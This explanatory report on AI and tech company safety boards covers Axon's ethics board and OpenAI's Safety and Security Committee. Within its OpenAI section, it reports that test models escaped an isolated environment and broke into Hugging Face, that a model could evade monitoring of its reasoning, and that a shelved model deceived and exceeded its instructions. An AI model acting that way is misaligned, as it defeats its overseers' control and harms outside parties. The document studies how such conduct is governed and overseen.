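In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire from a distance. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) reports that a subcommittee researched the proposal and the full board discussed it for more than a year. From the beginning, several members thought some uses, such as controlling protests or patrolling borders, were unacceptable. The board therefore considered only one use, replacing a gun when an officer could not safely approach an armed person. A Taser 7 dart reaches 25 feet at most, and officers usually need to be closer, so they often use their guns instead.

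The board first designed the safest pilot program it could. A person would decide on every shot, and the drone would never carry a gun. A lock would prevent firing until a supervisor confirmed that the shot followed the rules. The police would need permission from elected legislators, and Axon would disable the drones of any customer who misused them. Members then voted on whether to go ahead, assuming Axon would adopt every safeguard.

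Four members voted for the pilot. Police in the United States shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and a Taser that worked from a distance might save many of them. These members thought the safeguards were strong enough for a trial in a few cities.

Eight voted against it, mainly because they doubted that the safeguards would hold up outside a carefully chosen pilot. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and officers rarely pay personally when a court finds them liable for misconduct. Axon could check an agency before selling to it, but it couldn't check every officer the agency later hired. One study found that Florida police agencies employed nearly 1,100 previously fired officers in any given year.

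Research on Tasers did not settle the matter. At the board's request, Axon funded a literature review, which found only three studies that could show whether Tasers cause police to use more or less force. In Chicago, officers with Tasers used force 10% more often and fired their guns no less often, though force fell after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often on shifts that included someone with a Taser, but the more aggressive officers may have volunteered for Taser training first. In a Las Vegas training exercise, officers used Tasers in place of more severe force, but they faced no danger. Board members could therefore read the same evidence differently depending on whether they trusted police departments to follow rules, and that trust largely decided the vote.

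### From Uvalde to the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Axon announced that it had formally begun developing a drone armed with a Taser to stop mass shootings. Friedman says he begged Smith not to go public before consulting the board. Axon had told members about its plans shortly before the announcement, and they objected strongly. The board had not yet had a chance to explain its vote to the company.

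The plan went well beyond the one the board had reviewed. Drones would be stored behind covers in school ceilings, and an operator would fly them using the school's cameras. In its press release, Axon (2022) promised to incapacitate a shooter in less than 60 seconds, with a working proof of concept in 2023 and a full system in 2024. Smith had described a similar system in his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*. The board had discussed the idea briefly but never evaluated it, and had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance. Members also thought the plan was impractical. Many mass shooters wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and Axon later suggested that schools would have to cut openings in their doors for the drones.

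Axon disclosed in its press release that a majority of the board had advised against the earlier project, and it asked the board for further guidance. Smith told the Associated Press that he had gone public partly to start a public discussion and partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" with the police at Uvalde, who did not confront the gunman for more than an hour. In MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Friedman answered that Axon's timetable was a couple of years long, so it had no need to rush ahead without the board.

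Axon overrode the board when it decided to arm drones, which the members had always accepted it might do, but it bypassed them when it extended the idea to schools. Its operating principles covered technologies that the company was merely considering, so the members had the better case. Axon could argue that it had promised to discuss products only before launching them, and a school drone was years from launch.

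On Sunday 5 June Wael Abd-Almageed, a computer scientist on the board, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022) reported that Smith paused the project the same day. In a statement published on Monday, the nine wrote that they had joined knowing the board was "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject its advice before, but had now lost faith in the company.

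The best count is that nine of the 12 members of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022, though reports put the board's size at 11, 12 or 13. Schuett and colleagues use 11, the number of members named in the board's first report in June 2019, but the membership had changed by the time of the resignations, with eight people joining in 2020 and early 2021 alone. The figure of 13 comes from a Policing Project press release, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), which does not list the other four members. Friedman and colleagues, who were the resigning members, give 12 in their later and much fuller report, and that number matches the vote of eight to four.

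If twelve is right, at least one person who had voted for the police pilot also resigned. That member must have been willing to let Axon test an armed drone under strict conditions, but unwilling to stay after it announced a different one without proper consultation. The nine who resigned were academics, lawyers, researchers and campaigners, and none held a police post. The board had recruited several former police chiefs, so the members who stayed were probably those with police careers.

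### Resignation as a means of pressure

Axon went ahead despite the vote, but put the project on hold three days after announcing it. The resignations were probably the main reason, though they came during wide public criticism, and Smith attributed his decision to the public discussion as a whole.

Axon had gained credibility from the board members' reputations, and it lost that credibility when nine of them resigned together. Their non-disclosure agreements let them discuss anything Axon had made public, so the company's own announcement of the drone freed them to explain why they were leaving. In January 2023 they published their reasoning, the vote and all the safeguards they had designed. If Axon had developed the drone without announcing it, they could still have resigned, but they could not have told the public why.

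A serious drawback of resignation is that members can use it only once. The board disbanded soon afterwards, and Axon was free to design its replacement. The nine who resigned also lost their early view of a major police supplier's plans, which they had considered valuable to legislators and campaigners. Smith regretted that they had left before Axon could answer their technical questions, and staying would have let them review the school drone, as Axon had asked. But Axon had already announced that development was under way, so they would have advised more on how to build the drone than on whether to build it.

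Acquisti's withdrawal from Google's council put much less pressure on the company. He left alone, and the staff petition drew far more attention. He also left before the council had done any work, so he couldn't point to what Google was losing, as members of a board that has already published reports can.

### The replacement council and the drone maker

Axon announced its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in September 2022. According to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, the council reviewed "a limited number of products per year", while the old board had chosen its own topics and could comment on anything involving AI and policing. Axon called the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice-presidents led it. By September 2023 Axon had not posted the council's operating principles or any public reports by the council, and it refused to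 make members available for interviews.

Axon also would not say whether the new council was advising on armed drones. An ethics board can improve a company's image without limiting what the company does, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a council that publishes nothing is setting any limits. In its November 2026 press release, *Connected for Safety*, Axon still described the council as independent and credited it with "ongoing input and feedback".

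Axon remained interested in armed robots. In April 2023 it said it saw opportunities to add less-lethal weapons to robots in the longer term. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, which had already developed a device that makes a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. The purchase does not prove that Axon had revived the school plan. The company told The Markup that interest was strongest in areas of public safety, that the work was at an early stage, and that it had nothing for sale.

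The Jubitz Family Foundation, an Axon shareholder that promotes nonviolence, had submitted a proposal asking shareholders to vote to end the company's work on armed drones. The foundation complained that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice. Axon replied that drones might have replaced lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings it had analysed, but did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

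### Face recognition returns

In December 2025 Axon tested face recognition on body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, six and a half years after agreeing to keep the technology off its products. Edmonton Police Service said in *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) that up to 50 officers would use the cameras from 3 December, and that no other police service in the world had tested them.

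The cameras looked for about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list (Daily Excelsior, *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*). Police had flagged or issued a caution for 6,341 people, who probably made up most of the list (The Record, *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*). Officers wearing the cameras did not see the software's matches (Malwarebytes, *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams*, 2025). This protected people from being stopped because of a false match during the trial.

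In 2019 the old board had discussed a similar use, finding a small group of people on a local "most wanted" list. It worried about mistaken matches and about police gradually using the system for other purposes. Edmonton's list was much larger, with 7,000 people. The board had also asked for an open, democratic decision before any police force adopted the technology, and for proof that the software worked equally well on everyone. Outsiders could not easily check the software's accuracy in Edmonton because Axon would not name the outside company that supplied the face recognition model, UNB reported.

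A limited trial without alerts is a reasonable way to collect the evidence the board had said was missing. But a former board chair warned that the technology was advancing without enough public scrutiny or independent evaluation, according to Decoder.ca's *Edmonton Tests AI Body Cameras Amid Rising Privacy Concerns* (2025). In April 2026 Kate Robertson of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, called it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance program she had seen in Canada. The trial was due to finish at the end of December 2025, and whether it led to wider use is unclear.

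Weak hardware will also be less of an obstacle than in 2019, whatever software Axon decides to run. In October 2026, Axon (2026) announced a body camera with a better battery and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models.

### Which effects lasted

The board's product advice has probably lasted longest where Axon built it into the design or removed a feature altogether. Police departments were still buying Fleet 3 in November 2026, and there is no sign that Axon has brought back the social media tool. But outsiders cannot easily tell how many of the plate-reader safeguards remain, because the new council has not published a review that would show this.

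Axon's promise on face recognition held for six and a half years, more than half of them after the board had gone, so it did not depend on the members staying to remind the company. But Axon could drop the promise when it wished, and no independent board remained to judge whether the technology had met the 2019 conditions.

The resignations delayed Axon's armed drones. Axon had promised a working proof of concept for 2023, but in April of that year it still described robots with less-lethal weapons as an early concept. Part of the delay may have come from the technology, since Smith said after the pause that the original dates were only what might be possible.

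The board's reports are the part of its work most likely to last. Axon seems to have removed them from its website, but the Policing Project still publishes them, so anyone can compare the Edmonton trial with the conditions the board set.

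## What happened to OpenAI's safety committees and teams?

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the company's chief executive, unlike the outside boards at Google and Axon. It removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed within days to take him back. OpenAI has since given a Safety and Security Committee the power to halt releases, and has confirmed that power in agreements with two states. Over the same period, OpenAI broke up at least three of its safety teams. In 2026 it paused training and shelved a model because of safety concerns, but the public record does not show that the committee made any of these decisions.

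### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, which the nonprofit's directors controlled. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders, nobody outside the board could vote the directors out, and they chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board. In the subsidiary's agreement, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

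The board had six members in November 2023, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; the policy researcher Helen Toner; and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for a later board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, although it did not think Altman's conduct had made his removal necessary.

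Staff and investors had no vote, but they could take their work and money elsewhere. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to much of its technology, so a team that moved there could have continued similar work. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

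Late on 21 November the directors agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo kept his on a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

The directors could have refused to reinstate Altman and kept legal control of OpenAI. But they couldn't stop employees from leaving, and most of the company's researchers would probably have moved to Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Even a director who cared only about safety had reason to think that outcome worse than Altman's return.

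The directors also explained very little and gave no examples of Altman's lack of candour, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them did not. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors had kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Secrecy may have made the vote possible, but it left the directors without supporters among staff or investors when the letter came.

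People disagree about how much Altman's removal had to do with safety. WilmerHale attributed it to a breakdown of trust and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts are compatible, since directors who can't rely on what management tells them can't oversee safety either. The episode is weak evidence about what would happen if a board blocked one dangerous model, because employees who would leave over the dismissal of a popular leader might well accept a delayed product.

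### How the Safety and Security Committee gained its powers

The new directors created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, as OpenAI began training its next flagship model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reported that the committee would at first be purely advisory, and that Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, would lead it.

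The committee also included employees, among them Jakub Pachocki, who had just become chief scientist, and Matt Knight, the head of security, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model*. It had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices and planned to consult outsiders such as Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency. This membership gave the committee plenty of information, but its employee members worked under Altman, who helped to lead its review of his own company.

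In September 2024 the committee became a group of four outside directors: Kolter as chair, D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Of the four, only D'Angelo had voted to remove Altman. OpenAI announced that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee gained the power to delay releases but shared it with the full board, on which Altman still sat. The committee had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, which OpenAI released that month, but the company did not report whether the committee had asked for any changes.

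In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a new model needs. OpenAI's leaders then approve or reject the recommendation, and the committee oversees their decision. If the leaders aren't cautious enough, the committee has to notice the problem in a briefing that those same leaders prepared.

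### The conditions set by Delaware and California

Altman's removal and return led OpenAI to try to restructure itself, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. She had a say because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and state law has her represent its beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. After both offices intervened, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to put the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter includes a public purpose, and to leave the nonprofit in control.

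The two states dropped their objections in October 2025 in return for several conditions. One is that directors of the for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. Obsolete reported that Page Hedley, the former employee who criticised the overlap between the two boards, still counted this rule and the committee's power to halt releases among the deal's "silver linings".

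The committee also had to remain part of the nonprofit. Under its memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security, including the development and release of models. This is stronger than a power to delay, because the company needs the committee's agreement. But the memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice", which supports Kolter's view that the deal mainly confirmed existing powers. OpenAI must send the contract to the attorney general but is not required to publish it.

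The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and cannot sit on the for-profit company's board. He may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings as an observer, and he receives whatever its directors receive. These rights address a weakness of the 2024 arrangement, when the committee depended on briefings. But he still learns only what reaches the directors, so he may not hear about a problem that staff have settled among themselves.

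California kept some oversight of OpenAI through their memorandum. The nonprofit must give the state advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a new mission for the for-profit company. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change and bill the nonprofit. Senior managers must be available to meet with his office every quarter. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

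Advance notice is weaker than a veto, though it would give the attorney general time to go to court. The nonprofit also keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

Delaware and California both tried to reduce the overlap between the two boards. Delaware required that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the for-profit company's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 seems to meet that condition. According to the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, he joined its board and the committee but is only a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. California's wording calls for a "current" director besides the chair, so it is less clear whether a new arrival counts.

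Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, so he can probably question the company's technical claims better than most directors. He also advises a US government centre that tests AI models, but has agreed to stay out of all model evaluations and anything concerning OpenAI.

### The safety teams that OpenAI closed or reorganised

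OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company said it was spreading the members through its research groups to better integrate safety work. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Several people told Fortune at the time that the team never received the promised share.

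Leike complained about resources, and moving people to other groups does not address that. OpenAI could have answered him by publishing how much computing power the team had used. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had already lost several of its leading safety experts by the time the committee could delay releases.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for more capable systems. Miles Brundage, who led the team, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving. The team was split up, with its economists moving under OpenAI's chief economist and the other members joining various groups. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. But he said he was leaving partly because he wanted more freedom to publish, and he did not present the breakup as a punishment, so his departure is weaker evidence of a conflict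 over safety than Leike's.

OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to explain the company's mission to employees and the public. It had six or seven members. In February 2026 OpenAI closed the team and reassigned its members, calling the change a routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. The team did not test models, so closing it probably had little direct effect on the safety of releases.

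The Preparedness team matters far more to the committee. OpenAI set it up in October 2023 to measure whether models could help cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The press reported in August 2026 that the team had closed, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI was still applying its Preparedness Framework in September 2026, but the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework, so the framework could outlast a dedicated team. It would be useful to know who now runs the tests and whether they can take a bad result to the committee themselves.

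OpenAI's argument for integration has some merit, since safety researchers who sit with engineers see problems earlier and a separate team is easy to ignore. However, a separate team has a leader who can argue for its budget and resign in public after losing. If its members are spread across product groups, they report to managers who usually have launch dates to meet. OpenAI has not published enough about staff numbers or computing power for outsiders to tell whether its safety work grew or shrank after each change.

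Departing employees have continued to complain about OpenAI's priorities. David Robinson, a safety transparency lead who had worked there for more than three years, left in 2026 and called its safety culture broken, according to Tom's Hardware (*Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). His criticism, which would apply even if OpenAI had kept all its safety teams, was that the company releases systems gradually and fixes problems after they appear, whereas nuclear engineers and aviation experts plan for failure in advance.

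An OpenAI spokesperson defended the dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni by saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had accused the three of sharing the information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI identified neither the organisation nor the information. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the company seemed to be dismissing whistleblowers. The three may have broken a legitimate rule, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing what they shared.

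### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents (models acting on their own through software tools) that were using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). There is no public sign that anyone asked the committee, and a group of part-time directors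 could hardly have ruled on a weekend alert.

The power to halt a release could not have prevented this incident, because the main danger came from a model in internal testing. The committee's broader remit could have helped, since it covers safety practices during development. Before the test, its members could have asked how OpenAI isolated such models and who had the authority to stop a run. It isn't known whether they did. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" over pausing or ending such activity, which suggests it had been unclear who was responsible for those decisions.

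On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" and said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls and their effects. The technical report later described the investigation and the repairs as "subject to review" through the company's safety governance processes, including the committee. Neither document describes the committee making a decision, such as rejecting a proposed repair or ordering a test to stop. They show that OpenAI informed the committee and probably consulted it, which Google never did with its council.

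### The pauses and the shelved model

After the break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes all these decisions to "we" and does not mention the committee.

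OpenAI also gave its staff more authority to stop work. Under the new rules, a severe alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses the kind of judgement the on-call staff made in June. Such a rule would probably have done more to prevent the break-in than a stronger committee, provided that staff followed it even when a pause was disruptive.

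On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. The restart is a better test of the committee than the pause, because managers need no permission to be cautious, and an approval right has most force when they want to resume something risky. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), new safety requirements were in place before the restart, but the post does not name the person or body that judged them sufficient.

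The same gap exists for the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also better at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misconduct, and it could evade that monitoring in some tests when told to. OpenAI had to weigh better behaviour against weaker monitoring. An independent committee should have an opinion on that trade-off, but the overview does not report one.

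OpenAI halted training of its latest models again in late September, as reports of agents exceeding their limits accumulated. It then cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems and an employee rather than a member of the committee, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond its instructions to finish a task. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the company's view that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

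Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described OpenAI's decision to cancel the model as "seemingly unilateral". He meant that a private company had decided without a government, so the phrase doesn't show who inside OpenAI made the decision. Jackson credited the company for cancelling just before its annual developer conference, when some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. But he thought it reckless to rely on companies with such strong reasons to release. OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model, and outsiders have to trust it to fix the problems first.

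OpenAI's announcements about the August pauses and the reporting on the shelved model therefore don't show what role the committee played. It may have ordered some of these steps, approved them, or heard about them afterwards. It may also have influenced them without acting, because managers who expect the committee to refuse a weak proposal have a reason to withdraw it early. The only result that can be traced to the committee is still the advice that OpenAI adopted in 2024.

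Kolter does not discuss individual releases, citing confidentiality. That is a fair concern when a detailed account could reveal security weaknesses, but a short notice that the committee had approved a release, refused it or set conditions would reveal much less.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta, whose office had negotiated the committee's powers a year earlier, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He blamed a company culture that puts growth and fast model development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He called the break-in one of 80 known incidents and alleged that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it constantly monitored its tests.

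OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incident and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. The problem does extend beyond OpenAI, since other companies have reported escapes from test environments in 2026. But that is a weaker answer to the charge about the June warning, which concerns what OpenAI's own staff knew and did.

Bonta filed in San Francisco Superior Court, the court that the 2025 memorandum names for disputes. But CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes a case based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which also apply to companies without a safety committee. The claims are unproven. If the case reaches the point where California can demand internal documents, they may show whether anyone told the committee about the June alert and whether the committee approved the August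 restart.

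## What gives a safety board power over a company?

A safety board has power when a company expects to lose more by ignoring its decisions than by following them. The loss can come from a broken contract, the company's charter or bylaws, shares that elect directors, a statute, or publicity alone. Axon's board could rely only on publicity. OpenAI promised California a contract to back its committee's decisions.

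| Source of power | Who can enforce it | What can follow a breach | Who can repeal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a separate body | The body that signed it | Damages or an agreed penalty; sometimes a court order | Both parties, by agreement |
| Charter or bylaws | Directors and shareholders, in court | A court can cancel the company's decision | Whoever has the votes to amend them |
| Shares that elect directors | The holder of the shares | The holder replaces the directors | Shareholders, if the charter lets them end the arrangement |
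| Statute | A regulator or attorney general | Fines or a court order | The legislature |
| Publicity | Nobody in court; staff, customers and investors can react | Lost reputation, staff or sales | The company, by closing the board or restricting what members may say |

### What a contract can enforce

A contract can make an outside board's decisions binding, but Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence of disobeying the board is liability for breach of contract. A rich company may accept that liability as a cost of a launch.

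A company may pay little for breaking its contract with a safety board. Damages usually compensate the party that sues for its losses, and a board loses little money when a company releases a dangerous model. The contract can set a sum in advance, but American courts may refuse to enforce it if it is a penalty rather than an estimate of the board's loss.

A stronger contract would entitle the board to an injunction, a court order that requires or forbids an action. Unilever signed such a contract when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares what followed with events at OpenAI and Anthropic. After the sale, Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. Independent directors held nine of the eleven seats on Ben & Jerry's board, chose their own successors, and looked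 after the company's social mission and brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably judged harmful to the brand.

The arrangement held for about twenty years. According to the directors, Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Vermont in 2008 after they objected. But in July 2021 the directors decided, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would announce the end of its licence with Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel and in territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Zinger sued, and at least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in both places.

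The directors sued on 5 July 2022, after the transfer had closed, and the two sides settled that December. Unilever agreed to give $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups, and later to buy $2 million of almonds a year from Palestinian farmers for at least ten years. Zinger kept his rights, so the directors won these commitments but could not reverse the decision. The directors' contract promised them an injunction, but an injunction is most useful before a deal closes.

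Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Sales in the territories almost certainly became more secure. The harm to investors is less certain, because Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the same time as it published disappointing results. Fried has a possible interest in the subject, because he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes.

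### Charters, shares, statutes and publicity

A company can write a safety board's powers into its charter. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic have incorporated their for-profit companies, both directors and shareholders must normally approve a charter amendment. Bylaws are usually easier to change.

Delaware law also gives the board of directors the authority to run the company, and lawyers disagree about how much of that authority a company can sign away. The leading case concerned the investment bank Moelis, which had given its chief executive approval rights over most company decisions. In February 2024 a lower court ruled that those rights were void. Delaware's legislature responded that July by adding a section to its corporate law. According to Law360's *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into Dexit Debate*, the section lets companies sign contracts with stockholders that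 restrict corporate action or require stockholders' approval.

Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision* reported that on 20 January 2026 the state's Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the challenge had come too late. The court did not decide whether the rights broke the law, though it noted that Moelis could have put them in its charter. A company that wants its safety board's veto to survive a lawsuit therefore has good reason to put the veto in its charter. The new section could also help a board that owns stock, but not a panel of professors without shares.

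A safety board with shares that elect directors does not need a lawsuit, because it can replace directors who ignore it. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues listed this power among ideas for further research, and Anthropic gave it to its trust the same year. The safety board still relies on the directors it elects to act. Investors may also be able to end the arrangement by a large majority vote, as Anthropic's can. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's filing to mean that its founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

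A company and its shareholders cannot repeal a statute, even if the safety board agrees. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose amending corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI safety committee on its board of directors. A start-up could then no longer abolish its committee, but the law would not guarantee that the members, who would still be directors of the company, asked hard questions.

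Research on human subjects offers a working model of legal power. Universities submit such research to an institutional review board (IRB), which can refuse to approve a study. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) suggests adapting the rule that makes this review a condition of funding, so that AI developers would need a body with a veto to receive money, and defining in advance what would trigger a veto. However, IRBs protect the people who take part in a study and have no authority over third parties or later uses of the findings. This is a serious gap in the model for AI, because many of the harms from an AI model fall on third parties after its release.

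A board can put public pressure on a company without going to court, but this depends on what its members are allowed to say. The company can keep the board's advice private through a confidentiality agreement, or close the board before it publishes anything. Members can also resign in protest, as members of Axon's board did.

### Design choices

Schuett and colleagues break the design of an ethics board into five questions about its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They suggest that a board could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, support risk assessments, review the company's risk management, interpret its ethics principles, or protect whistleblowers. Release decisions give a board its clearest chance to intervene, but a board that oversees only releases would miss an accident during testing like the one at OpenAI. Extra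 review can also backfire if other teams check their own work less carefully because they expect the board to catch mistakes.

An external board is more independent than an internal one, which depends on good relations with managers or directors. An external board could also serve several companies and build expertise. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept a strong external board, and later evidence suggests they were right. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI providers and found that only three gave directors oversight through anything like a risk committee. Nine scored 10% or less on this measure, and in most cases the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead. The scores cover only written policies, so they may miss unwritten practice. They also go out of date. Anthropic, for example,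 lost marks for lacking a risk committee, which it has since created.

Schuett and colleagues think a special committee will often be the best way to choose the first members. After that, the board should choose new members itself, since a company that fills vacancies can gradually change the board's direction. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never because of a member's decisions.

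Voting rules can decide cases too. On a ten-member board, a majority takes six votes if the rules count every member, but only four if they count those present and seven attend. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high threshold could bias a board towards inaction. A deadlocked board blocks a model's release if the company needs its approval, but allows the release if the board must vote to stop it. The board also needs the right to call emergency meetings itself, or the company could release a model between scheduled ones.

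A contract that makes a safety board's decisions binding should specify whether the company can ever override them. One option is to let the company's directors override a decision if they reach the same voting majority as the safety board did. Overriding a unanimous decision would then require a unanimous vote of the directors.

### When does a company follow its board?

The effect of these choices is easier to see in a simple condition, offered here as an illustration. A company follows its board when

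C ≤ qR + pS

Here C is the cost of complying, q is the chance that an override becomes public, R is the damage if it does, p is the chance that someone enforces the decision, and S is the penalty. For an advisory board, S = 0.

Suppose a company called Larkfield is about to launch an AI assistant for pharmacists, and its advisory board asks for three more months of testing. In this invented example, the delay would cost $40 million in sales. If the public learned that Larkfield had overridden the board, the loss of customers and staff would cost it $100 million. But the board's advice is private, so Larkfield estimates only a 20% chance of a leak. The expected cost of an override is 0.2 × $100 million, or $20 million. That is less than the cost of the delay, so Larkfield launches on time.

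| Case | C ($m) | qR ($m) | pS ($m) | Expected cost of override ($m) | Larkfield's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | 40 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0 | 20 | Launches |
| Board may publish | 40 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0 | 60 | Waits |
| Private advice, with a penalty | 40 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 45 | Waits |
| Board may publish; rival launches | 70 | 60 | 0 | 60 | Launches |
| Private advice, with a penalty; rival launches | 70 | 20 | 25 | 45 | Launches |
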